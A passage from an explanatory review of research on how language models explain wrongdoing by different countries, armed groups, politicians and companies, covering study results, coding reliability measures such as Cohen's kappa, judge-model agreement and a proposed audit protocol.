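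The excess of 0.25 is therefore evidence that models assign responsibility less evenly when the countries are in conflict. It is weak evidence about the causes they give, and the judge also agreed with human annotators less on attribution than on any other dimension.

### Disputing the facts for one country only

Much of the unevenness in the two Qwen models comes from objections like the one about Yemen. Qwen3.5-122B disputed the scenario for only one country in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Excluding every pair with such an objection lowers the total for Qwen3.5-122B from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its 2.85 for control countries. For Qwen3.5-397B, the total falls from 4.16 to 3.11, against 2.43 for the controls. The remaining excess over the controls is about as large as in the other models.

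Abboud and colleagues suggest that part of this difference reflects accuracy rather than favouritism. A model trained on data about which countries own heavy bombers will treat one version of the scenario as plausible and the other as wrong. Two further tests support this explanation. Telling the models to assume all stated facts were accurate lowered the total by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the models' training data, raised the total for Qwen3.5-397B by 1.19.

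Accuracy doesn't explain all of it. Of the 260 one-sided objections across all models, 56 disputed a country's status, for example by saying that it isn't a state, which is often a political position. Someone who asks about the implausible version also still gets a more doubtful account of the same crime.

The pairs with the highest average totals were China and Taiwan (5.33), Russia and Ukraine (5.24), Israel and Palestine (4.85), and Iran and Israel (4.56). Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89) and Greece and Turkey (3.13) had the lowest, both within the range for control countries. Models were presumably trained on far more partisan writing about Taiwan and Ukraine than about Eritrea, and developers may also have added safeguards for the best-known conflicts.

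The Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved. Their totals for pairs that included China were higher than their totals for other pairs of countries in conflict or tension, by 1.63 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 2.43 points for Qwen3.5-397B. The difference was at most 0.55 points for any other model. MiniMax-M2.7 doesn't show this pattern, so it isn't common to all Chinese models. The figures also don't show whether the Qwen models favour China or its opponents, because Abboud and colleagues report which country came off better only for all seven models together.

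### Which countries come off better

For each pair of answers, the judge also named the country that benefited from any difference. It found a clear direction in 69% of pairs in conflict or tension and 54% of control pairs. Abboud and colleagues then repeated the judging on a smaller set of answers, first with the countries' names visible and then with the names replaced by "Country X" and "Country Y".

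| Favoured country | All answers with a direction | Smaller set, names visible | Smaller set, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel over Iran | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| South Korea over North Korea | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine over Russia | 86% | 82% | 72% |
| United States over China | 76% | 79% | 54% |
| Ethiopia over Eritrea | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| Kosovo over Serbia | 69% | 73% | 70% |

Hiding the names nearly removes the lean towards the United States and considerably weakens the leans towards Israel and South Korea. Part of those leans may therefore come from the judge's own view of the countries. But hiding names can also remove information that a fair judge would use, and the test can't separate these two effects. The lean towards Ukraine holds up better, but each figure in the smaller set comes from only about 30 pairs of answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

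Some directions aren't reliable. For Israel and Palestine, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and China and Taiwan, the judge favoured one country under the main method and the other when Abboud and colleagues asked it only which country came off better. Between two invented countries, Aurelia was favoured over Ferrum in 76% of the pairs with a direction, possibly because its name sounds nicer. That lean is as strong as the one towards the United States over China.

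The user's nationality had little effect on the answers, so the models showed little sign of imitating in-group loyalty by siding with the user. When prompts came from "a law student from" the aggressor or the target country, some answers shifted towards the user's side and others away from it. The net shift towards the user's side was between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-397B.

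Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) found a broadly similar ranking of countries in a much larger study of single sentences, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of countries, politicians and companies into sentences that already contained enough evidence for the right label, and sixteen open-weight models labelled each sentence. Scandinavian countries and Switzerland got the most favourable labels, and North Korea, the Gaza Strip and Syria the least favourable. Russia scored lower when the prompts were in Russian than when they were in English, which is somewhat against the idea that a model favours the country whose language is used in the prompt.

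Israel's score depended heavily on the task. It was above the average country's on three tasks, but well below it (−0.427) when models had to decide whether a breach of international law was ordinary or serious. This is compatible with the lean towards Israel over Iran, because Elbouanani and colleagues compare each country with all the others rather than with a single opponent.

Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) seems to point the other way, but how often a chatbot criticises a leader is separate from how it explains the leader's actions. A model could criticise a Western president often while blaming each failure on circumstances, and say little about a dictator except that he is cruel.

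### Soldiers and rebels in Nigeria and Cameroon

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) conclude that models are lenient toward state forces. They gave six models short reports of real events, 1,000 from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, with equal numbers involving state forces and non-state groups such as rebels and militias. The models sorted each event into one of six types, including battles and violence against civilians. ACLED, a project that records political violence worldwide, had already classified the same events. Four were small general-purpose models. Muki and Owolabi trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on ACLED's records of African conflicts.

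People classify an event before they explain it, as with the shove in Duncan's experiment. Someone who thinks a killing happened in battle may see nothing to excuse.

All six models gave the label "violence against civilians" less often to events involving state forces than to events involving rebels. The gap was 18 to 36 percentage points in Nigeria and 4 to 16 in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi describe this as unequal treatment "in identical tactical contexts", but the soldiers and the rebels were in different events and may have done different things.

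AfroConfliBERT matched ACLED on 97.2% of the 1,000 Nigerian events but still had a gap of 30.7 points. With 500 events in each group, one error can change the gap by at most 0.2 points, so the model's 28 errors can account for at most 5.6. The remaining 25 points or so must come from ACLED's own classifications. Unless ACLED is biased, Nigerian state forces attacked civilians in a smaller share of these events.

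Error rates give a fairer test because they compare the model's label with the correct label for each event. The table shows the error rate for state forces minus the error rate for non-state groups in Nigeria, in percentage points. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Label given | Real attacks on civilians recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
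| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6† | −0.8 |
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7† |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5† | −5.3† |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5† | −7.3† |

The evidence supports the claim of bias for some models. Mistral was much worse at recognising attacks on civilians when state forces carried them out, and Llama produced false accusations against non-state groups far more often than against state forces. For Gemma and AfroConfliBERT, the gap almost disappears. In Cameroon, five of the twelve error gaps were significant, and two of those disadvantaged the state. OLMo recognised attacks by state forces more reliably than attacks by others, and AfroConfliBERT was more likely to produce false accusations against state forces.

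Some of the remaining gap may arise because attacks by soldiers are harder to classify. In one report from Cameroon, soldiers shot a man they had mistaken for a separatist. ACLED counts this as violence against civilians, but Mistral and OLMo called it a battle. A report that separatists had kidnapped a truck driver is less easily mistaken for a battle. Llama and Mistral's classification of a report from Nigeria is harder to defend. They called it a protest, though the report described a soldier firing into a crowd during local elections and killing a girl.

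The obvious test is to take one report and replace the soldiers with rebels. Muki and Owolabi mention such a swap in their methods, from "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group", but the swaps in their results only replace one name for state forces with another, such as "military" with "security forces". No model changed its label significantly more often after these swaps than after neutral edits, such as moving an event from Monday to Tuesday. These results can't show whether the models would classify the same act differently if rebels had done it.

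A stronger result is that the labels depended on how the reports were worded. Across the six models, adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21% of the Nigerian tests and adding "using excessive force" changed it in 19%, compared with 4% for neutral edits. This suggests another way a bias towards states could arise. A model that learns about soldiers from army press offices and about rebels from their victims could favour the army without any general tendency to trust states.

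### Left and right

Most research on politics in language models measures opinions. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Both the models and the human participants mostly scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. A model's opinions don't show whether it explains one party's bribes differently from another's.

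*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) comes a little closer to this question by testing which parties models associate with good acts, such as reporting their own members' crimes, and bad ones, such as rigging a national election. But this measures stereotypes about who offends and doesn't test how a model explains the offence.

Other researchers give the model a political identity. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), models playing Democrats and Republicans rated articles about each party's scandals roughly one step apart on the rating scale. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged everyday disputes. Those with an authoritarian-right persona blamed the narrator most, and those with a libertarian-left persona blamed the narrator least. These results show that a model can imitate a partisan observer when asked. Neither study shows how a model with no assigned identity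 responds when only the wrongdoer's party changes.

Elbouanani and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on this question. In one of their tasks, a model judges political misconduct in sentences such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties", with X replaced by the name of each of 984 politicians. The model can classify the conduct as a minor lapse (3 points), a conflict of interest (2) or a matter that requires investigation (1).

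The score for a name is the average of these points, weighted by the probability the model gives each label. Suppose the probabilities for one politician are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The score is then 0.3 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.9. For another politician they might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 2.1. To make sentences comparable, Elbouanani and colleagues subtract the mean score of all names in the same sentence (μ) and divide by the standard deviation (σ):

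δ = (s − μ) / σ

If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, the first politician gets −0.5 and the second +0.5.

Right-wing and far-right politicians scored an average of −0.052 across misconduct and three other tasks, while centrist, centre-left and left-wing politicians scored +0.040. The gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a politician's name rarely matters much in any one sentence. But the gap appears consistently across models, languages and prompt wordings. The models also favoured female politicians over male ones by about the same amount, and other studies have likewise found more lenient treatment of women.

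The political gap is hard to interpret because the models were judging real politicians with existing reputations. Donald Trump had the lowest score of any politician (−0.87), followed by Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63), and both men had well-known legal troubles. A model that treats a new allegation against Berlusconi as more serious may be reacting to his record rather than his party. An audit could avoid this problem by using an invented mayor and changing only the mayor's party.

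Another task is closer to causal explanation because the model chooses whether the motive behind a policy was the public good, populism or lobbying. Far-right politicians averaged −0.131, against 0.017 for everyone else, so models more readily gave them a discreditable motive for the same policy. That could affect how much readers blame them. But all three options explain the policy by the politician's motives, so the task can't show whether a model would excuse one side's politicians by citing pressure from donors or a weak ethics law. Most of the policies also aren't misconduct.

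As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models to explain the same act of corruption or political violence when committed by someone on the left and by someone on the right, and then sorted the causes in their answers. The evidence on labels suggests that open-weight models treat the right slightly more harshly, but a label of "requires investigation" doesn't show how a model would explain what the politician did.

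### Companies and the people who run them

Elbouanani and colleagues also tested 1,200 companies. In one task, models rated violations of regulations on a scale from no violation to fraud. Banks and other financial firms got harsher ratings than average for identical sentences (−0.139), though the models rated the quality of their services favourably (+0.103). Agricultural firms showed the reverse (+0.101 for violations and −0.079 for quality). The models therefore seem to associate particular faults with each industry, rather than just favouring some industries over others. This may be because so much writing about banks is about financial scandals.

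Western companies also got better scores than companies from the Global South, by an average of 0.068 across the tasks. None of these results compares a company with a person, and Elbouanani and colleagues didn't ask for explanations.

*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that Claude strongly rejected the view that a company's first duty is to its shareholders, while Llama and DeepSeek models tended to accept it. A model that rejects this view might be more likely to blame corporate wrongdoing on greed, but this is an untested guess.

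There appears to be no controlled evidence on how models explain the same offence by a company and by an individual. Such evidence would also be harder to collect than evidence about two countries. Suppose the developer who paid the inspector $5,000 is a self-employed builder in one prompt and a large construction firm in the other. The firm has managers, lawyers and written rules, so more people could have stopped the bribe, and a harsher answer about the firm might be reasonable.

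Coding the explanations is also difficult. If a model writes that the firm's bonus scheme rewarded managers for finishing early, the cause is systemic for the manager who paid the bribe but closer to personal for the firm, which designed the scheme. An auditor would need to decide before coding whether the wrongdoer is the manager or the firm, because this explanation shifts blame from the manager to the firm.

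## Can annotators and judge models code these explanations reliably?

Every count in an audit depends on someone deciding whether a sentence gives a personal, situational or systemic cause. If two careful coders label the same answers differently, a gap between groups may come more from the coding than from the model. Researchers therefore have at least two people code some of the material separately, then calculate inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often their labels match, corrected for chance.

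### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders sort 100 causal statements about the building inspector into "personal" and "not personal". Each calls 80 of them personal, and the two give the same label to 80 statements. That sounds good, but coders who use one label most of the time will often match by luck. If they had labelled at random in the same proportions, both would have said "personal" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the statements and "not personal" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

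κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

The low figure reflects a real problem. With these totals, both coders label only 10 statements "not personal", and each gives that label to another 10 that the other labels personal. So when one coder sees a situational or systemic cause, the other agrees only half the time, and an audit of attribution asymmetry depends on those statements.

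*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several programs could find seven frames in news articles about the 2022 mpox outbreak in the United States. A simple program that only looks at which words appear matched a human coder's labels 83% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.28, because most articles lack most of the frames and a program can usually match the coder by guessing "absent". Meta's Llama model matched slightly less often, at 81%, but its kappa was much higher, at 0.46.

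Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, in which values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate, from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher near perfect. Communication researchers often prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 statements about the inspector, alpha is also 0.38. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Researchers usually cite Klaus Krippendorff's own thresholds of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

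Coding errors usually shrink the measured gap between groups, provided the error rates are the same for both. In the invented audit of bribery cases, 45% of the causal statements about group A were systemic, as were 20% of those about group B. If a coder recognises 80% of systemic statements and wrongly calls 10% of the others systemic, the measured shares become 41.5% and 24%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 17.5. Error rates that differ by group are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. Kappa won't reveal errors that both coders make.

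### How journalism researchers code responsibility

Journalism researchers have faced this problem for decades. In *Framing European Politics*, Semetko and Valkenburg analysed 2,601 newspaper stories and 1,522 television stories from around the time of the 1997 European summit in Amsterdam. They looked for five frames (responsibility, conflict, human interest, economic consequences and morality), of which responsibility was the most common. Their coders answered yes/no questions about each story, such as whether it suggests that some level of government is responsible for the problem, or whether it suggests that an individual or group is.

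Coders can answer narrow questions like these more consistently than a broad one like "Is this story about responsibility?" But a yes to either question counts towards the same frame, so a high score indicates that somebody is held responsible in the story, but not who. The text about the inspector's boat and the text about the city's frozen pay could get similar scores. An auditor who uses these questions should report the answers to each one separately.

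In 2008, the communication researchers Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring argued for coding the elements of a frame one at a time. Coders record which problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy a text contains, following Entman's four functions, and a statistical procedure then groups texts with similar combinations. Kunjar and colleagues explain that this was partly meant to avoid "coder frames", which people find when they look for whole frames and which reflect their own first impressions of the material.

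Coding causes, judgments and remedies separately also suits an audit, because they don't always go together. An answer might cite frozen pay and still call for the inspector's dismissal, and a coder who had to choose between a "corrupt inspector" frame and a "failing city" frame couldn't record it properly.

Agreement on whole frames can be modest even between the people who defined them. Kunjar and colleagues' two coders read a sample of articles, chose seven frames and defined each using Entman's four elements. When they first labelled 100 articles, their kappa averaged 0.57. It rose to 0.84 after they discussed their differences and coded again. On the easier task of deciding whether an article was really about mpox, their kappa was 0.82 in the first round and 0.97 in the second.

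The frame most like a systemic explanation covers bureaucratic obstacles, scarce resources and incompetent institutions. Agreement on it rose from 0.64 to 0.86. Agreement on the hardest frame to code, international relations, rose from 0.39 to 0.71.

For anyone planning an audit, the 0.57 is a better guide than the 0.84. By the second round, the coders had discussed the frames they disagreed on, so agreement rose partly because they had persuaded each other. A newcomer who had only the written definitions would probably agree with them less. The coders also labelled whole frames as present or absent, so their results don't show whether coding each element separately would have worked better.

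### Attempts to automate the coding

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, and several researchers have tried using a model instead. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (García-Corral, 2025) comes closest to what an audit needs. Eight research assistants coded 1,238 Al Jazeera, BBC and CNN headlines about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Each headline was coded three times for whether it stated a cause and its effect, and the majority answer was used. The assistants also marked the words that expressed the cause and the effect. García-Corral then trained BERT, a small language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, to do the same.

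On headlines it wasn't trained on, BERT scored 0.81 for detecting causal claims and 0.93 for marking the cause and the effect. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The published figures imply that 124 of the 185 test headlines were causal and that BERT found 106 of them and wrongly flagged 13 others, for a kappa of about 0.63. The test compares BERT with the majority vote of three codings per headline, so it doesn't show how often those codings differed.

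The 0.93 is impressive, but the task is narrow, because a headline counts as causal only if it states both the cause and the effect. A chatbot asked why an inspector took a bribe might well reply, "He wanted a boat. The city had frozen pay for nine years." Neither sentence mentions the bribe, so under this rule the answer contains no causal claims. BERT also doesn't sort causes into types, so a coder would still have to decide which are personal and which are systemic.

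The method can show whom a text presents as the source of events. Across all 4,993 headlines García-Corral collected, all three outlets placed Russia in causes more often than in effects. In headlines about attacks, CNN tended to place Hamas in the cause, while Al Jazeera tended to place Israel in the cause. An auditor could use the same measure to check whether a model names one army as the actor more often than another, but it wouldn't reveal what reasons the model gives for either army's actions.

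Kunjar and colleagues tested models on the harder task of recognising frames. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average kappa of 0.63, slightly above the two coders' 0.57 in their first round. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers scored Claude against one coder's final labels. Claude's kappa also varied greatly by frame. It was 0.95 for a frame about racial disparities and the stigmatising name "monkeypox", 0.68 for the failure of institutions, and 0.42 for how prepared the country was.

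Training on 400 labelled articles barely helped Llama, whose kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.48. Kunjar and colleagues also had Llama write its own set of frames, and five of the seven human frames had a close counterpart in it. But when Llama labelled articles with its own version of a frame and then with the similar-sounding human version, the labels differed. An auditor who rewords a category halfway through can therefore change the results unintentionally.

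In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked a small Llama model to choose the main frame of each of 700 news texts about immigration from a list of 14, with 50 texts for each frame. When the model had to summarise the text, consider at least two frames and justify its choice, it matched the existing human label 36% of the time, compared with 28% without these steps. Agreement rose to 42% on a sample with the natural mix of frames, mostly because a few frames are very common.

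| Source | Task | Match with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Corral | Whether a headline states a cause and an effect | 83% | 0.63 |
| Kunjar and colleagues (Claude) | Whether each of seven frames is present | 87% | 0.63 |
| Alonso del Barrio and colleagues | Which of 14 frames is the main one | 36% | 0.31 |

(The kappas in the top and bottom rows follow from the published match rates.)

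The model's 36% is low, but people also often disagreed with the existing labels. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had ten people choose the main frame of ten of these texts, and they picked between three and six different frames for every text. On average, only 32% of their choices matched the existing label, and for one text nobody chose it. The researchers had deliberately included five texts on which the model disagreed with the label, so the ten may have been harder than most. Still, we can't expect a model to reproduce a single label that people often don't choose either.

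The same ten people rated how much sense the model's arguments made, from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the ten texts ranged from 2.7 to 4.5, with a mean of 3.9, though the researchers' summary gives 4.1. People often found the model's argument sensible even when they had chosen a different frame. A persuasive justification from a judge model is therefore poor evidence that its label is right.

The models in these tests are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, which may do better. But more capable models won't help much where people disagree about how to apply the categories.

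### How well judge models agree with people

In their study of how models treat countries in conflict, Abboud and colleagues made the most thorough check of a judge model in this field. Two master's students scored 50 pairs of answers on the judges' five scales, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the judges' scores. Half of the pairs were chosen at random, and the other half were those on which the two judge models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7, disagreed most.

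| Agreement (weighted kappa) | All 50 pairs | Random pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Between Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Between GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Weighted kappa penalizes a one-point difference much less than a three-point one. The two students reached 0.75 while giving exactly the same score only 66% of the time, because they were within one point of each other 99% of the time. On the difficult pairs, Claude's agreement with them dropped to 0.24, while their agreement with each other was still 0.67. The random half has only 25 pairs, and the plausible range for Claude's 0.69 is 0.34 to 0.81.

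Claude agreed with the students least on attribution (kappa 0.38) and most on loaded language (0.62). But the two judge models agreed with each other most on attribution (0.78 across the whole study). This may be because the examples in the judges' instructions mostly concern whether a sentence names who acted. Two models can apply that test consistently, while people may think about responsibility more broadly. Agreement between two judge models doesn't show that either is measuring what people mean by attribution.

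The judge models were more reliable for comparisons than for absolute scores. On average, Claude scored each scale 0.30 points lower than the students, and GLM-4.7 scored it 0.55 points higher. But both ranked the seven tested models in nearly the same order, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of the study's 21 statistical comparisons. When Abboud and colleagues swapped the order in which Claude saw the two answers in a pair, it gave the same total only 44% of the time, so the team averaged the scores from both orders.

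Hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's total bias scores, which fell by only 0.20 points more on the 15-point scale for countries in conflict or tension than for invented countries. But as the earlier results for Israel, South Korea and the United States showed, it did change which country Claude identified as favoured. A judge can therefore be fairly reliable about the size of a difference and less so about its direction. The students and Claude identified the same favoured country in 96% of the pairs where both identified one, but both had the countries' names, so the same assumptions about those countries may have influenced both sets of judgments.

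An earlier round of checking shows why people shouldn't see a judge's scores before giving their own. Twenty annotators reviewed labels from a previous version of the judge and accepted 81% of them. Claude's kappa against the reviewed labels was 0.74 overall, but only 0.33 on those the annotators had corrected. Abboud and colleagues recognised that seeing the scores had probably inflated the agreement, and used these labels only to tune the judge and choose a second one.

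Han's audit of explanations shows that a judge's scoring method can change the conclusion. Han scored the same GPT-5.1 answers with three methods. An older method gives a single overall score, another scores features such as who acts and how the answer frames the situation, and the third directly compares the two answers in a pair. The table shows the average difference under each method when only the group label changed (surface), when roles replaced the labels (structural), and when the prompt supplied evidence (conditional).

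| Scoring method | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Separate features | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Direct comparison | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Group labels appear to cause the largest differences under the older method but the smallest under the other two. This disagreement is more serious than one judge being stricter than another, because an auditor would draw opposite conclusions about the effect of labels depending on the method. In eight families of prompts about disputed topics such as targeted scholarships, the surface difference averaged 1.25 when Han scored features and zero when the judge compared the answers directly.

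Han also asked a second person to read 20 selected cases without seeing the first reading. The second reader broadly supported eight of the first reader's readings and disagreed with six. The other six cases involved patterns that don't show up in difference scores, such as both answers siding with the same hiring policy. For a pair about women-only support spaces, the first reader was highly confident that the answers were unequal, and the second was just as confident that they weren't. Han chose the cases to illustrate different problems and doesn't present them as a formal test of agreement, so 8 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how often readers would agree in general.

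### Why coders disagree

Coders often disagree about whether a sentence gives a cause at all, even before they choose a type of cause. Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell found that coders trained only with a manual agreed poorly about what counted as causal language. They then compiled a list of causal constructions and told coders to mark only those. Such a list makes coding more consistent but excludes implied causes, which are common in explanations of wrongdoing. For example, if somebody has just asked why an inspector took the money, readers will take "The city had frozen pay for nine years" as a cause, even though the sentence contains no causal construction.

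Even clear causal language can be hard to categorize. Cao, Williamson and Choi (2022), in *A Cognitive Approach to Annotating Causal Constructions in a Cross-Genre Corpus*, distinguish between causing, enabling and preventing an event, and note that many borderline cases make these categories difficult to apply. They have coders follow a series of decisions instead of relying on intuition. The missing audits in the bribery case illustrate the difficulty, since they only enabled the bribe.

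A single sentence can also contain several causes. "Nine years of frozen pay had left him unable to cover his gambling debts" gives a systemic cause and a personal one, so a coder who must pick one label has to choose almost arbitrarily. Some of the disagreement about migration news probably arose this way, because the ten annotators had to choose one main frame for texts of about 250 words. The mpox coders could mark every frame they saw. Letting coders answer yes or no for each type of cause removes this source of disagreement, though they can still differ over what the sentence implies.

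Coders may agree on the cause an explanation gives but disagree on whether it excuses anyone. "Builders there treat a payment as part of the price" could be read as background, an excuse for the inspector or an accusation against the city. Han reports that human readers differed over whether an explanation was neutral, mitigating or justifying, and that judge models sometimes treated a detailed defence of a policy as neutral explanation. If the codebook has only one scale from "blames the person" to "blames the system", coders have to settle this question individually, and their codes won't show how they did.

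Political loyalty probably affects these decisions too. García-Corral cites research showing that people play down their own party's responsibility for bad outcomes. A coder who dislikes the mayor may be quicker to see missing audits as the cause of a bribe. If both coders dislike the mayor, they may agree almost perfectly, and their shared bias will not be visible in the high kappa. Coders with opposing views would get a lower kappa, but it would be a better measure of how ordinary readers would understand the text.

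A judge model may share the slant it is supposed to measure. Suppose 30% of a model's causal statements about each of two groups, A and B, are systemic. If the judge recognises 90% of these statements for group A but only 60% for group B, it will report 27% and 18%, a 9-point gap that doesn't exist. The opposite pattern would hide a real gap. A second judge with the same slant would agree with the first, so the error would appear confirmed.

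Abboud and colleagues used a judge from a different company than the tested models, so no model coded explanations from its own family. The judge may still share the tested models' slant, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. A better check is to change only the group named in a finished explanation and have the judge code it again. Any consistent change in the labels must come from the judge, because the rest of the explanation is the same.

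### A workable protocol

The auditor should start with a codebook that has separate entries for causes and for mitigation, and test it on answers that won't be part of the audit. Worked examples help more than abstract definitions. For answers to the question of why an inspector took a bribe, they might look like this:

| Sentence in the answer | Code | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "He wanted a boat." | One personal cause | Count an implied cause if it answers the question |
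| "Pay was frozen and nobody audited permits." | Two systemic causes | Count each cause, not each sentence |
| "The developer threatened to have him fired." | One situational cause | Threats and orders belong to the immediate circumstances |
| "Anyone on that salary would be tempted." | One systemic cause, plus mitigation | Code an excuse separately from the cause |

Next, someone who won't do any coding should remove each group's name and any other details that identify it. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the countries' names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in about 45% of the pairs from active conflicts. Also removing leaders, capitals and other identifying details cut this to 10%. When the explanations are about individuals, such details include first names, pronouns, neighbourhoods and places of worship. Some explanations will still reveal the group, particularly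 those that cite discrimination, so the auditor should also have a sample coded with the groups visible and compare the results.

At least two people with different politics should then code a random sample before they see each other's labels or a model's. The 100 statements in the opening example would be too few, because with a sample that small the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.62. With 600 statements, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.1 either way. The invented audit has about 1,600 causal statements (400 answers about the two groups, with about four statements each), so two people could code 600 and leave the other thousand or so to models.

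Two judge models from different companies can code every explanation, including the sample that people coded. They should use the same codebook, and if they compare answers in pairs, they should see each pair in both orders. The auditor should settle the wording of the models' instructions before looking at any gap between groups. Otherwise the auditor could easily try several scoring methods and keep the one with the most striking result.

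The auditor should report how well coders agreed before any discussion, separately for each type of cause and each group. An overall kappa of 0.75 could hide 0.85 for group A and 0.60 for group B, which would suggest that coders find explanations about group B harder to interpret or bring different assumptions to them. The auditor should also report the gap between groups that each coder's labels produce. If two people find gaps of 24 and 19 points and two judge models find 27 and 12, the direction is well supported but the size is uncertain. If one coder finds a gap in the opposite direction, the auditor should publish the disputed sentences rather than average the results.

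## When is a different explanation justified?

Careful coding of a model's answers can show that it cites low pay more often when explaining one group's bribe-taking than another's. Whether this is unfair depends on what the model should have written instead, which people judge by at least three standards. Under the first, identical treatment, the explanation should stay the same when only the group changes. Under the second, fidelity to evidence, explanations may differ wherever the causes differ. Under the third, correction for history or power, one side may be owed context that the other isn't, because of past wrongs or because it is much weaker.

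Suppose two building inspectors each take $5,000 to approve a block of flats without inspecting it. The inspector from group A works in a city that froze pay nine years ago and stopped its audits. The inspector from group B earns a good salary in a city that audits every permit. That city barred members of group B from senior posts until 1998, but nothing connects the ban to the bribe.

| Standard | Explanation of A's bribe | Explanation of B's bribe |
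|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment | The same kinds of cause as for B | The same kinds of cause as for A |
| Fidelity to evidence | He wanted the money; pay was frozen and nobody audited | He wanted the money |
| Correction for history or power | He wanted the money; pay was frozen and nobody audited | He wanted the money; his city long kept his group out of senior posts |

A model that cites frozen pay for A and only greed for B fails the standard in the top row, meets the one in the middle row, and gives an incomplete explanation under the one in the bottom row.

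### Identical treatment

Treating these two inspectors identically gives a bad result, because the model would have to leave out the frozen pay for A or invent it for B. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of group-blindness more generally in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. For example, the United States military draft applies only to men, so a model that gave men and women the same answer about it would be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire when groups differ.

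Defenders of identical treatment can reply that it should apply only when the facts are the same, as in the conditional view of Han's audit. Few people would dispute this version. For example, if both cities froze pay, the model should mention pay for both inspectors or for neither.

Swapping the group labels is still an imperfect test, because changing the group sometimes changes the facts. B's city barred only B's group, so if an auditor swaps the labels, the prompt describes a ban that never happened. This hardly matters for a question like why someone wanted a boat, but it is a serious problem when discrimination is a possible cause, because no second prompt can then be identical in everything but the group.

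Wang and colleagues also distinguish between questions of fact, questions of value, and mere associations. Whether the city had a ban is a question of fact, while whether to mention it when explaining the bribe is partly a question of value. If a model links B's group with bribery because the two often appear together in its training text, that link is an association and would not be justified under any of the three standards.

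### Fidelity to evidence, and who invaded whom

Evidence narrows the choice of causes but seldom leaves only one. A's inspector wanted a boat and had frozen pay, so a model could accurately mention either. The evidence may also be lopsided, for example if reporters looked into pay in only one city. Still, a model can give the same evidence the same weight for both groups, and researchers can sometimes check its claims against what happened.

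Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, made such a check for the war in Ukraine. They asked four models to forecast prices on a betting site for 111 questions about the war, 65 of them about territory, such as whether one side would control a certain city by a certain date. They then analysed the wording of 444 pieces of reasoning that the models wrote while forecasting.

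Russia was the grammatical subject 60% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. The verb "capture" appeared near Russia 143 times and near Ukraine 16 times, and "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The models wrote 60 times about what would follow if Russia succeeded, but never about what would follow if Ukraine did.

Much of this asymmetry comes from the war itself and from the questions asked. Russia invaded, and answering a question about whether Russia will take a city usually means describing what Russia does. To describe both countries as acting equally often, a model would have to say falsely that Ukraine was advancing into cities it already held.

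One count is harder to explain this way. Only 3 of the 65 questions about territory ended in a yes, yet a search for set patterns found just two mentions of what would happen if Russia failed. The search may have missed other wording, such as "if the city holds".

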